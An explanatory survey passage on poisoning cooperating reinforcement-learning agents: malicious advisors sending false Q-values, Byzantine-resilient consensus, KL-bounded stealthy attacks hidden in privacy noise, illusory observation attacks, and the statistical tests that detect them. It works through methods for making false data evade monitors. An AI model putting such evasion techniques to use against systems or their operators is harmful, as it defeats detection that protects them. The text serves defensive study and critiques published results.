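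Random draws do not favour any action, though, so they only dilute the honest advice. A liar that wants to push the robot left can shuffle its table before applying the privacy rule. Its messages then have the same pattern of repeats as those of an honest advisor with a different table. This disguise makes the lie much weaker because, averaged over many messages, the rule shrinks the differences between actions to about 6.6% of their true size. The disguised liar therefore pushes left only as hard as one honest advisor pushes right. A liar that sends its shuffled table without noise pushes about 15 times as hard, but the repeat test can catch it.

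### Averaging away a liar

BRNES limits the influence of liars rather than trying to identify them, partly through how an advisee picks its advisors. An advisee asks only robots within a distance equal to the square root of the grid's area per robot. On a 10 × 10 grid with ten robots, this is about three squares in each direction, which usually includes about four other robots. This zone moves with the advisee, and all robots start each episode in random positions, so the same liar is unlikely to advise the same victim for long.

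The moving zone does not reduce the overall share of liars among the advisors. If four of the ten robots lie, an honest robot advised by four of the other nine will face at least two liars 64% of the time.

The advisee averages the values it receives for each action and mixes the result into its own table:

new Q-value = w × own Q-value + (1 − w) × average advice

Hossain and colleagues set the weight w to 0.85, so each round of advice moves the robot's estimate 15% of the way towards the average. The robot then acts and learns from the reward as usual, with a learning rate of 0.1.

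Suppose the robot already has the correct values from the table above, and ignore the privacy noise for now. Three honest advisors report the same values, 6 for right and 3 for left, and one liar reports 3 for right and 10 for left. The average advice is (3 × 6 + 3)/4 = 5.25 for right and (3 × 3 + 10)/4 = 4.75 for left. The robot still prefers going right, however often it receives this advice.

With two liars, the averages are 4.5 for right and 6.5 for left. After one round, the robot's own values are about 5.8 for right and 3.5 for left, so it still goes right. After seven rounds they are about 5.2 and 5.4, so it turns left. Its bad experience on the left lowers that value a little each time, but the next advice raises it again. The weight of 0.85 therefore delays the left turn but doesn't prevent it.

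One extreme value can also move an average by any amount. In this example, a single liar could change the robot's choice by reporting more than about 13 for left. A range check would stop this, because no route earns more than 10.5.

The privacy noise makes the robot much easier to mislead. With ε at 1, the honest advisors' reports average 4.6 for right and 4.4 for left, instead of 6 and 3. If a single liar reports 3 for right and 10 for left without adding noise, the average over all four advisors is 4.2 for right and 5.8 for left, and repeated advice like this makes the robot go left instead of right. An advisee could correct for the noise by scaling up the differences between actions, but it would need hundreds of honest messages to do so reliably.

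### Time to the goal

Hossain and colleagues compared BRNES with AdhocTD and DA-RL on three grids, with 5, 10 and 20 robots. They measured the average learning time before the robots reached the goal, in seconds:

| Grid | Attackers | AdhocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| 5 × 5 | 40% | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| 10 × 10 | 0% | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 10 × 10 | 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
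| 30 × 30 | 0% | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| 30 × 30 | 40% | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

On the medium grid, the attackers made AdhocTD about 21 times slower, DA-RL 2.6 times slower and BRNES 1.6 times slower. The paper's headline result is that BRNES is 8.32 times faster than AdhocTD under attack, but AdhocTD was not designed for false advice and has no defence against it. The comparison with DA-RL, which BRNES beats by a factor of 1.41, is more informative. DA-RL was not designed for false advice either, but it uses advice only to adjust how likely the robot is to pick each action. The robot still learns its Q-values from its own rewards, which may be why false advice does less lasting damage.

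Without attackers, BRNES was slower than AdhocTD on all three grids, by a factor of six on the smallest. Some of the extra time goes into computing zones and averages, and some is due to the privacy noise. BRNES learned faster when Hossain and colleagues weakened the noise.

BRNES did better in these experiments than the worked example would suggest, since a 40% share of attackers should often be enough to outweigh the honest advisors. One possible reason is that, under the published settings, a robot asks for advice about a state only after visiting it at least 100 times, when it has already learned much from its own rewards. Advisors can also give advice only 10,000 times, so the attackers' influence would eventually end if they kept to this limit. The experiments compare complete methods, so they don't show how much the moving zones, the weighting or the late start contributed.

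### When agents have to agree

Robots in BRNES could learn the task alone, so they can give advice little weight. In other systems, each agent sees only its own rewards or costs, but the goal is to find the policy that is best on average for the group. An agent cannot find that policy without information from the others.

QD-learning, a distributed form of Q-learning, solves this by having each agent combine two corrections. One is the usual Q-learning update from the agent's own costs, and the other pulls its Q-values towards those of its neighbours in the communication network. The first correction weakens over time relative to the second, so the agents end up with the same Q-values.

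This lets one agent control what the whole network learns. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, proved that if one agent never changes its Q-values, all the others eventually adopt them. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same weakness in a related method, where a single agent that ignored its neighbours made the whole network pursue that agent's goal.

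Xie and colleagues also prove that this kind of lie can be impossible to detect. Suppose two honest robots have costs of 2 and 4 for a route, and a third wants the group to believe that the average cost is 10. It behaves exactly as an honest robot with a cost of 24 would, which makes the average (2 + 4 + 24)/3 = 10. Since 24 could have been its real cost, no test of its messages can expose it. The proof applies to every algorithm that always finds the optimal policy when all agents are honest, but it assumes that any cost is believable. If everyone knew that costs never exceed 10, the liar could raise the average to at most 5.33 undetected.

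A defence therefore cannot always reach the exact optimum. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, prove that no algorithm can always recover the honest agents' average value for a policy, even if every agent can communicate with every other and rewards contain no randomness. An algorithm may still find a weighted average, but if up to f agents may lie, it cannot guarantee that more than h − f of the h honest agents will have any weight. With ten honest agents and up to three liars, three honest agents may have no influence on the result, because an honest agent with unusual rewards can look just like a liar.

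### Trimming extreme values

Xie and colleagues propose a version of QD-learning in which each agent discards extreme values from its neighbours' reports before using them. For every state and action, it drops the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it drops all the values on that side. In the example with one liar, the robot's own value for left is 3 and its neighbours report 3, 3, 3 and 10. With F at 1, it drops the 10. If the liar sent a shuffled 6 instead, the robot would drop that too, even though 6 lies within the range of the whole message, because it compares only values for the same action.

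The guarantee is approximate. Let R be the largest difference between any two honest agents' optimal Q-values, where each agent's values are those it would learn from its own costs alone. Every honest agent's Q-values eventually stay within R of the honest group's optimal values. If the group's optimal values for different actions are at least 2R apart in each state, every honest agent learns the best policy. If all honest agents have the same costs, R is zero and the result is exact. With γ at 0.8, if average costs differ by at most 0.1 between agents, R is at most 0.5, so a gap of 1 between actions is enough.

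The network must not change, and no honest agent may have more than F liars among its neighbours. The network must also be (2F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. Without such links, a group could trim away all information from the rest of the network. The method also assumes that a central controller chooses the actions and that all agents can see them.

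BRNES does not meet these conditions, because its robots keep changing neighbours. Trimming also isn't guaranteed to help a robot with two liars among its four advisors, because each honest agent needs at least five neighbours when F is 2.

### Checking copies instead

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, argue that trimming itself distorts the result. One agent may discard another's honest value while the other keeps the first agent's value, so some agents influence the group more than others. In their method, each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. The receiver accepts the value only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree, regardless of its size.

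This protects against an attacker who tampers with messages between honest agents. The attacker can corrupt up to F links in each round. In the first round, this can give false copies to 2F agents, because a corrupted link affects the agents at both ends. In the second round, the attacker can falsify another F copies. At most 3F copies can therefore be false, so if 3F + 1 agree, they must be correct.

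Under this attack, all agents eventually learn the exact optimal values if the network has enough redundancy. Any two agents must share either no neighbours or at least 6F + 1, counting a direct link between them as one shared neighbour. The pairs that share at least 6F + 1 must also link all the agents into one connected group. The time needed to check this condition grows with the cube of the number of agents. Checking (2F + 1)-robustness is far harder, and no efficient general method is known.

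Lee and Panagou's method requires a dense network. They simulated ten robots with 42 of the 45 possible links, one of which was corrupted in each round. The robots had to find the pair with the lowest cost for each of six tasks. With trimming, they learned the wrong pair for four tasks, while Lee and Panagou's method found the right pair for all six. The simulation was a hard test for trimming because only the robots assigned to a task had costs from it. All honest reports of high costs therefore came from those robots, and trimming tends to discard these values.

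Lee and Panagou's exact result assumes that every agent is honest, so it does not contradict the impossibility proofs. A lying advisor could send the same shuffled values to all its neighbours, and all the copies would match.

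## Hiding false values in privacy noise: the optimal attack and the optimal test

The idea that optimal false data look like honest data, which Hossain and colleagues applied to shuffled Q-values, comes from earlier work on sensors and databases. Giraldo and colleagues studied an attacker who intercepts a published number, such as a traffic count, and replaces it with a false one. The publisher has added random noise to protect people's privacy, so the recipients expect the number to be slightly wrong. The attacker knows the true value and the distribution of the noise, and wants the false numbers to be as high as possible on average while still resembling honest ones. The mathematics would be the same if the numbers were rewards or Q-values.

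The optimal attack is the one that does the most damage at a given level of detectability. Damage is how much the attack raises the average, and detectability is the KL divergence between the false and honest values.

### Deriving the attack

Let f₀(y) be the probability density of honest values, which is a measure of how common each value y is, and let fₐ(y) be the density of false ones. The attacker chooses a limit γ and solves

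maximize the average of y under fₐ, subject to KL(fₐ ‖ f₀) ≤ γ

Suppose the attacker has a candidate for fₐ and considers a small exchange, making one value slightly rarer and the value one unit above it slightly more common. This raises the average by the same amount wherever on the scale the attacker does it. The added divergence, however, depends on the likelihood ratios fₐ/f₀ of the two values. For each bit of probability moved, it equals the difference between the logarithms of those ratios. If the exchange were cheaper in one place than in another, the attacker could do more of the cheap one, undo some of the expensive one and get a higher average for the same divergence. In the optimal attack all such exchanges must therefore cost the same, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by a constant amount per unit of y. This gives

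f\*(y) = f₀(y) · e^(y/κ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker sets κ so that the divergence is exactly γ. A smaller κ favours high values more strongly. Giraldo and colleagues get the same formula from the calculus of variations, by adding a small multiple of an arbitrary function to the best density and requiring that no such change improves it.

For example, suppose honest rewards are 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the attacker makes the likelihood ratio grow by a factor of 1.5 per unit of reward, the three rewards get weights of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights give probabilities of 21%, 32% and 47%. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.26, and the false distribution's divergence from the honest one is 0.053.

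The formula is older. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) treats it as a known result and uses it to calculate how wrong a simulation can be when its assumptions are slightly off. It shows that for small γ, the largest possible shift is about √(2γ) standard deviations, whatever the shape of the honest distribution. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the same problem as a way to make decisions that still work if the data are misleading. In both works, the adversary is imaginary and represents what the analyst doesn't know.

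Lam also assumes that extreme honest values are very rare, whereas Giraldo and colleagues state their theorem for any distribution. Without this assumption, there may be no optimal attack. Suppose the probability that an honest value exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, so the average is 2. An attacker can replace about one value in 1,400 with a random honest value from above a million. This raises the average to more than 1,400 with a divergence of at most 0.02, and using a higher threshold than a million can raise it without limit. Ratings and other rewards within a fixed range don't have this problem.

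### Two kinds of privacy noise

If honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, multiplying the curve by the exponential factor gives the same bell curve, shifted toward higher values by √(2γ) · σ. The attacker can therefore carry out the optimal attack by adding that amount to every honest value.

The number of readings a detector needs follows from a threshold in *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism*. With a single reading, the shift must be at least 3.29σ to keep false alarms and misses to 5% each. Averaging n readings divides the noise by √n, so a detector that knows the honest average needs about (3.29σ/shift)² readings.

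| Limit γ | Shift | Chance of catching one false reading (at 5% false alarms) | Readings needed for 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2σ | 7% | about 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.45σ | 12% | about 54 |
| 0.5 | 1σ | 26% | about 11 |
| 8 | 4σ | 99% | 1 |

Laplace noise, another common choice for privacy, has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. In an example from Giraldo and colleagues, four people's numbers add up to 2.5, and the database publishes the sum with Laplace noise of scale b = 2, which corresponds to a privacy budget of 0.5. If the attacker sets γ to 0.1, the optimal density still peaks at 2.5 but falls more slowly above the peak and faster below it. The false values average about 3.8, and about 65% of them are above 2.5, compared with half of the honest values. A detector that compares averages needs roughly 60 readings to keep the rates of false alarms and missed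 attacks both near 5%.

Large values are more common with Laplace noise than with Gaussian noise, which helps an attacker who is willing to take more risk. If γ is 2, the average false value is about 10.0, compared with 8.2 for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Halving the privacy budget doubles b, which doubles the shift the attacker can achieve for the same γ.

### Where the resemblance comes from

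When γ is small, these false values resemble honest data because the attacker required them to. The attack with γ = 8 is also optimal, since no other attack with that divergence raises the average more, but a detector would catch it on the first reading 99% of the time. The theorem describes the best attack for someone who has already decided how closely to imitate honest data. It does not show that damaging attacks generally resemble honest data, or that an attacker who wants the smallest total change would choose this attack.

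Research on power grids shows this difference. *Data-Injection Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that minimizes the sum of two quantities, the information left to the grid's operator and the divergence from honest measurements. In simulations, a detector often caught the attack that was optimal by this measure. A later version gives the divergence more weight, which makes detection less likely but leaves the operator with more information.

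Even an attack designed to be as hard to detect as possible for a given amount of damage can be detectable at times. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), an attacker adds a constant bias to the signals of a control system. The alarm threshold is set for a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The optimal attack crosses this threshold when it begins, then quickly drops below it and stays there, while a randomly chosen attack with the same impact stays above it. A monitor that ignored brief alarms would miss the optimal attack.

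Small biases also become detectable as readings accumulate. The divergences of independent readings add up, so n readings have a total divergence of nγ. To stay equally hidden over a longer record, the attacker must shrink each shift in proportion to 1/√n, so their sum can grow only with √n. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves the corresponding rule for secret radio messages, where a sender who hides in bell-shaped noise can send only about √n bits in n uses of the channel. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) notes that the sender also needs to know a lower limit on the eavesdropper's noise.

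Under this rule, an attacker can only slightly mislead a learner that averages its rewards. To keep a detector with a 5% false alarm rate to a 7% chance of catching the attack after 10,000 rewards, the attacker can raise each reward by only 0.002σ. The learner's average has a random error of about 0.01σ, five times the hidden bias, so an attack this well hidden can only change choices that were nearly ties.

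The calculation assumes that the detector knows the honest average, which is realistic when the publisher adds the noise to a known value. A bandit learner doesn't know its arms' averages, so the homogeneity test misses a constant shift of any size.

### What the divergence measures

*Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) gives practical reasons for using the KL divergence as the limit. With this limit, the analysis doesn't depend on the choice of detector, and it suits an attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use. But the link between divergence and error rates is most exact for long records. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth for short records, and leaves finding a better one to future work.

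If an attacker replaces one reading in a thousand with a value that honest data never take, the KL divergence is infinite because that value is proof of tampering. The KL limit therefore rules the attack out, however large γ is. But a detector that sees a single reading has only a 0.1% chance of encountering the value, and an attacker who needs only a few false readings might accept that risk.

Attackers who don't optimize for stealth can leave obvious traces in privacy noise. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies surveys in which each participant adds noise to their answer before sending it and some participants are fake. Its method looks for unusual patterns in the fake answers. It identified the fake users with 100% accuracy in almost all tested settings, but the paper notes that this isn't always possible when the attacker adapts to the detector.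 The noise therefore doesn't hide an attack unless the attacker imitates its distribution.

### The best test and the game behind it

If a defender knows both the honest density f₀ and the attacker's density f₁, the best test is to compute the log-likelihood ratio

Λ(y) = ln( f₁(y) / f₀(y) )

and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. For any given false alarm rate, no other test catches more attacks. The difficulty is that the defender has to choose f₁ first, and the attacker may respond with something else.

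Giraldo and colleagues treat this as a leader-follower game. The defender chooses and discloses a test, and the attacker then chooses the density fₐ with the highest average, subject to a limit γ on the average value of Λ. The defender wants the test that makes this highest average as low as possible. Such problems are usually hard to solve directly, so the researchers reverse the order and let the attacker go first. The defender then knows the attack and sets f₁ = fₐ. The average of Λ is then the KL divergence, so the attacker faces the original problem and chooses f\*.

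They then show that this pair of choices also solves the game in its original order. If the defender expects f\*, the formula for the attack turns Λ into

Λ(y) = y/κ − ln Z

This is linear in y, so the average of Λ depends only on the average of the false values. Any attack with a higher average than f\* would exceed the limit γ, so the attacker can't do better by switching to another density. Against f\*, the defender can't do better than the likelihood-ratio test. The attack and the test therefore form a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating. This argument uses a different measure of success for each side, the average false value for the attacker and the chance of detection for the defender.

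When readings arrive one at a time, the defender can keep a running total of Λ. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The defender raises an alarm when the total passes an upper threshold, accepts the data as honest when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for more data. With thresholds of about 2.94 and −2.94, false alarms and misses are each close to 5%. Against an attack with γ = 0.02, the test then needs about 130 readings on average to reach a decision, roughly half the 270 that a fixed-length test needs.

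An attacker can try to keep this test undecided for as long as possible. For the test to last 1,000 readings on average, γ must be at most 0.00265, which allows a shift of 0.07σ. Giraldo and colleagues prove that the best density for this purpose has the same exponential form as before. But the attack only delays the decision, and the test still raises an alarm with 95% probability when it ends.

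The sequential test adds up evidence across readings, so it can catch attacks that a threshold on single readings misses. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than 1.645σ above the expected value, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. An attacker who always reports a value 1.6σ too high never triggers it. The sequential test, set to detect a shift of 0.2σ, would raise an alarm after ten such readings.

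When a system is too complicated for a formula, both sides can learn their strategies. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) does this for a navigation service. The attacker falsifies the travel times that drivers see, and the defender decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. The defender loses reward while vehicles are still on the road and is penalized for each false alarm. Each side repeatedly trains a best response to the other's current mix of strategies. This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the false data, but the quality of the result depends on how well the training works.

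### Are weaker attackers easier to catch?

Giraldo and colleagues conclude that their test will work even better against an attacker who knows less than they assumed. But they prove only that no attack that keeps the average of Λ within the limit raises the average value further than f\*. A less capable attacker may do less damage without being easier to detect.

Suppose the defender expects a shift of 0.2σ, but the attacker wrongly believes that the noise is half as wide as it is and shifts the values by only 0.1σ. At exactly half the expected shift, the average of Λ is zero, so the running total doesn't drift, and the test classifies the data as honest about half the time. An attacker who knew the true noise would escape only 5% of the time. If the attacker also draws the false values from the narrower bell curve, a separate check of their spread would soon reveal the attack, but the likelihood-ratio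 test doesn't measure spread. An attacker who overestimates the noise shifts the values too far and is caught sooner.

The conclusion also assumes that every attacker pushes the average in the direction the defender expects. If someone lowers the values instead, Λ becomes strongly negative and the test quickly classifies the data as honest. The defender can run a second test for downward shifts by changing the sign of κ. Neither test would catch an attacker who leaves the average unchanged, for example by shuffling Q-values between actions.

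### Traffic counts and electricity meters

Giraldo and colleagues tried the attack on data from a stretch of the I-880 motorway in California, where 27 sensors in the road report every 30 seconds. A control centre turns the reports into estimates of traffic density, measured in vehicles per mile per lane. The attacker controls 15 of the sensors for two hours around midday, when traffic is flowing freely, and wants the estimates to show a traffic jam. The alarm threshold gives a false alarm rate of 2%, and the attacker lets the alarm rate rise by at most one percentage point.

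Without privacy noise, the attacker could add 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane. With bell-shaped noise for a privacy budget of 0.4, the attacker could add 38.3, about 16 times as many, and the centre saw a jam that didn't exist. At one sensor, the false jam took less than an hour to build up. With the new sequential test, the same sensor showed slight congestion but no jam.

The attack works gradually because the centre predicts each reading from earlier ones. Each false reading equals the centre's prediction plus a small bias. The centre then moves its estimate towards that reading, so its next prediction is higher, and the attacker adds the next bias to that. The detector checks only the difference between reading and prediction, which stays small. A comparison with sensors outside the attacker's control, or with the usual traffic at that hour, might expose the growing error.

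The amount of noise also explains much of the result. Its standard deviation was 1,406 vehicles per hour per lane, or about 22 vehicles per mile per lane at the free-flow speed of 65 miles per hour. The researchers call this level of privacy minimal, but the noise is nearly as large as the whole range of free-flowing traffic, which in the model becomes congested at about 30 vehicles per mile per lane. With Laplace noise, increasing the privacy budget from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the attacker's maximum impact by about 75%, as expected, since the noise shrank to a quarter.

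Their other study simulates an electricity market with 1,405 households. The operator regularly adjusts the price based on the gap between supply and demand, and smart meters add noise to hide each household's consumption. After eight days, an attacker starts falsifying the reported gap, so the operator sets the wrong price and creates a real imbalance. The false alarm rate is 5%. The attack had little effect without privacy noise but caused a large imbalance with a privacy budget of 0.1. The new test reduced that imbalance but did not eliminate it.

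The paper concludes that attacks on systems with privacy noise do orders of magnitude more harm, but its only direct numerical comparison, for the motorway, is the factor of 16. In both studies the defender knows the noise distribution exactly because the defender chose it, whereas someone monitoring a learning agent's rewards would have to estimate how they vary.

### When a whole sequence looks honest

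Each value in a sequence can look normal even when the sequence as a whole is impossible. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022) shows this with attacks that change what a trained agent observes. The attacks don't change the agent's rewards, but the agent doesn't see those after training.

In their example, an agent on a small grid walks towards a goal and must avoid a square of lava. The smallest attack that leads it into the lava changes a single observation of its position, which makes an ordinary step forward look like a diagonal jump. An agent that knows how its moves work can tell that this is impossible. From the start, a different attack reports every position one row too high. The agent then sees a normal walk to the goal while it is walking into the lava. This attack changes more observations than the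 smallest one, but the agent can't detect it.

A sequence is statistically identical to an honest one only if the KL divergence between them is zero over the whole record. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves that an attack on a control system is strictly stealthy if and only if this divergence is zero for records of every length. Such an attack can still do harm if the task has some randomness to exploit.

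Suppose an agent starts each episode in room A or room B with equal probability, and needs to turn left in A and right in B. An attacker who always shows it the wrong room makes it fail every time, but the agent still sees each room half the time, as it would without an attack. If the agent instead starts in A 70% of the time, always showing the wrong room would make it see A only 30% of the time. The attacker can still lie in 60% of episodes without changing how often the agent sees each room, by showing A whenever the truth is B and showing B in three out of seven cases when the truth is A. If every episode starts in A, any lie about the starting room is detectable.

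In a later version of their work, Franzmeyer and colleagues build a "perfect illusory attack" on this principle. The starting positions in their simulated tasks are symmetric around some point, so the attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image. If a pole leans left, the agent sees it leaning right. From then on, the attacker feeds the agent's actions into a simulator and shows the agent the results. The agent sees a consistent world, but not the one its actions affect. No test of the observations alone can detect the attack, but the attacker needs an accurate simulator and control over everything the agent observes from the start.

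They also trained a less demanding attack, which maximizes harm while paying a penalty for observations that differ from what the simulator predicts. They compared both with SA-MDP, an existing attack that is trained to do as much harm as possible and limits only the size of each change. The detector scores how unusual each step looks and adds up the scores, with a threshold set for false alarms in 3% of episodes. The table gives the agent's reward, followed by the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm:

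| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Trained illusion | Perfect illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Running robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopping robot | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

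SA-MDP did the most damage on every task but was almost always detected. The illusions did less damage, though often not much less. On the hopping robot, the perfect illusion only lowered the reward from 958 to 679, so an undetectable attack doesn't necessarily do much damage.

The trained illusion is easier to detect than the low alarm rates suggest. It never triggered the detector on the running robot, but honest episodes trigger it about 3% of the time, so around a hundred episodes without an alarm would be suspicious. The simulated robots also follow fixed laws of motion, so a detector with an exact copy of the simulator could notice even small deviations.

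Ten graduate students also watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart, and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP videos but only 32% of those with the trained illusion, close to the 34% they marked among videos without an attack. This supports the claim that people can't see the difference, but the sample was small, the cart videos lasted only ten frames, and participants who marked a third of the normal videos were weak detectors. An expert who watched the same machine for weeks might do better.

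The earlier *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) examines the tradeoff between harm and detectability for an attacker who changes an agent's actions instead of its observations. The exact problem was too hard to solve in general, so the attack limits an upper bound on detectability instead. The best attack under this limit picks its actions partly at random. *CIVA* (2026), a study of agents that act on camera images, includes for comparison a looser version of the illusory attack that only keeps each false image close to a predicted one.

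Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend giving agents at least one source of information that an attacker can't reach. In one of their grids, the attacker moves two landmarks to lead the agent to the wrong square but can't move the walls. The agent could discover the attack by checking the distance between the landmarks and the walls, and then find its way by the walls alone. Trustworthy rewards would also reveal an attack. When the running robot is attacked, its observations suggest a normal run, but its true reward falls from 2,595 to 6.

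Reward poisoning reverses the situation, and the agent sees true states but false rewards. The equivalent of a perfect illusion is a set of false rewards that another, equally plausible task would have produced without an attack. A detector that doesn't know which task is real can't tell from the record alone whether the rewards were poisoned, so it needs to check at least some of them against a source the attacker doesn't control.

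## The noise-hiding attack tried on cooperating robots

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hossain and La (2023) applied the attack of Giraldo and colleagues to robots that share Q-values. In their version, called PeLPA, malicious advisors add biased noise to their Q-values and pass it off as the noise that honest advisors add for privacy. The robots learn much as they do in BRNES, but honest advisors add Laplace noise to each Q-value instead of picking at random among their four values. As before, the optimal attack shifts the values furthest for a given KL divergence γ, which Hossain and La call the degree of poisoning.

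### A wider threshold

The assumed detector compares each Q-value it receives with a historical standard for that state and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold τ. When honest values carry privacy noise, the operator has to loosen the threshold, as in the traffic-counting example. Here the operator does so by multiplying τ by a tolerance factor κ.

How much room this gives the attacker depends on the noise. Hossain and La set its scale to the learning rate times the range of the rewards, divided by the privacy budget ε. With a learning rate of 0.1, rewards from −1.5 to 10 and an ε of 1, the scale is 1.15. An advisor redraws any noisy value that falls outside the range of the rewards.

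Suppose an action's standard value is 5 and τ is 1. The noise moves an honest report of 5 by more than 1 about 41% of the time, so the detector flags too many honest reports to be useful. With κ at 5, fewer than 1% of honest reports trigger it, but an attacker can exaggerate by up to 5 instead of 1 without being detected.

Noise with a scale of 1.15 is enough to hide how a single reward changed a Q-value in one update. Under Hossain and La's definition, hiding the whole Q-value with the same privacy budget would require ten times as much noise. The robots therefore had less privacy than the stated ε of 1 suggests, and the attackers had less noise to hide in.

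### How the attacker sets the bias

The attacker wants to lower the advisee's confidence in the action it currently favours. They start with γ at 1, draw a false value for every action, and check whether the favoured action's false value is lower than the advisee's estimate. If it is, they send the message. If not, they raise γ by one and draw again, until γ passes 12. This requires knowing the advisee's Q-values, which the published algorithm takes as an input, although the description of the attacker's knowledge mentions only the task, the goal's position, the advisee's state and the privacy settings.

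The algorithm adds the same bias, on average, to all four Q-values, which doesn't change which action has the highest value. The harm must therefore come from how it selects messages to send. In the messages that pass the check, the favoured action happens to have a low value while the others are inflated.

Raising γ makes such a message less likely, because it pushes all the values up. Suppose the attacker and the advisee both value the favoured action at 6. About 6% of draws pass with γ at 1, where the average bias is 2.7, and about 3% pass with γ at 2 or more. If no draw passes, the attacker sends a message in which all four values cluster just below 10, whatever the true values are. This message carries almost no information about which action is better, so it dilutes the honest advice without favouring any particular action.

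The false values also don't follow the optimal density. Hossain and La quote its formula, but their algorithm only shifts ordinary Laplace noise by the density's average. This would produce the optimal density if the noise were Gaussian, but not with Laplace noise. At the lowest setting, where γ is supposed to be 1, the shifted noise has a divergence of about 1.47 before the range limits apply. The attack is therefore easier to detect than an optimal one with the same average bias.

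Even a divergence of 1 is large. A detector that knew the honest value and had a 5% false alarm rate would catch roughly half of these shifted values from a single reading of each.

### Slower robots

Hossain and La tested PeLPA in a game in which several robots chase a target on a grid with moving obstacles. An episode ends when the first robot reaches the target. They used three grids: 5 × 5 with five robots, 10 × 10 with ten and 15 × 15 with twenty. On each, either none, 20% or 40% of the robots were attackers. They set ε to 1 throughout, ran 5,000 episodes and averaged ten repeats. On the medium grid, they found:

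| Attackers | Average steps to the goal | Episodes until the best average reward | Episodes until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.52 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.33 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.36 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

With two attackers among the ten robots, the route to the goal was 51% longer, and with four it was 64% longer. The first two attackers added nearly four steps, and the next two added only about one more. Convergence took 19% longer with two attackers and 39% longer with four.

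The first and last columns are hard to reconcile. Hossain and La define convergence as the point where the Q-values are almost exactly optimal, and the attacked robots reached it long before episode 5,000. Their routes should then have been about as short as those of the other robots. The average number of steps may include the early episodes, when the robots were still learning. Or the convergence measure may only show that the Q-values had stopped changing, in which case the attack could have permanently worsened the robots' policies.

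### No alarm that could ring

The published settings for these experiments list a threshold τ of 100 and an enlarged threshold of 100,000. All advice, honest or false, lies between −1.5 and 10. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.8, even a robot that earned the top reward of 10 at every step would have a Q-value of only 50. No message could therefore differ from a plausible standard by 100, so a detector with either threshold would never have raised an alarm. In any case, neither the published learning algorithm nor the attack includes a detection step.

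A usable threshold might have caught some of the attacks. With a threshold of 5, as in the example above, honest advice about an action worth 3 would trigger an alarm less than 1% of the time. At the highest degree of poisoning, about 82% of the false values for that action would exceed 8 and trigger the alarm. The same threshold would miss every exaggeration about an action worth 6, because values are capped at 10.

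The evidence for evasion comes from a separate test without robots. Hossain and La added privacy noise to 100 random numbers and counted how many fell outside a fixed threshold. The noise produced many more outliers, and multiplying the threshold by a tolerance factor of up to 9 brought the count back down. When they replaced the ordinary privacy noise with the attack's noise, the count stayed normal while the average error grew. This shows that a loosened threshold can miss biased values. But 100 independent numbers have no history, states or competing actions, and counting outliers does not detect a moderate shift in every value.

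Hossain and La expect stronger privacy to help the attacker, but they never varied ε in the robot experiments, so the results don't show that the noise made the robots more vulnerable. They also didn't compare their attack with a simpler one, such as the shuffle from BRNES.

The experiments do support the claim that a minority of bad advisors can slow a group of learners considerably, even though each robot gives its own Q-values a weight of 90%. The arithmetic in the argument about the loosened threshold is also correct. Whether PeLPA can evade a working detector remains untested.

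### Noise as cover in federated learning

Better tests exist for federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. Each party trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server that averages the updates. An update can reveal something about that party's data, so the parties may add noise to their updates before sending them. An attacker who controls some of the parties can send false updates, much as a malicious advisor sends false Q-values.

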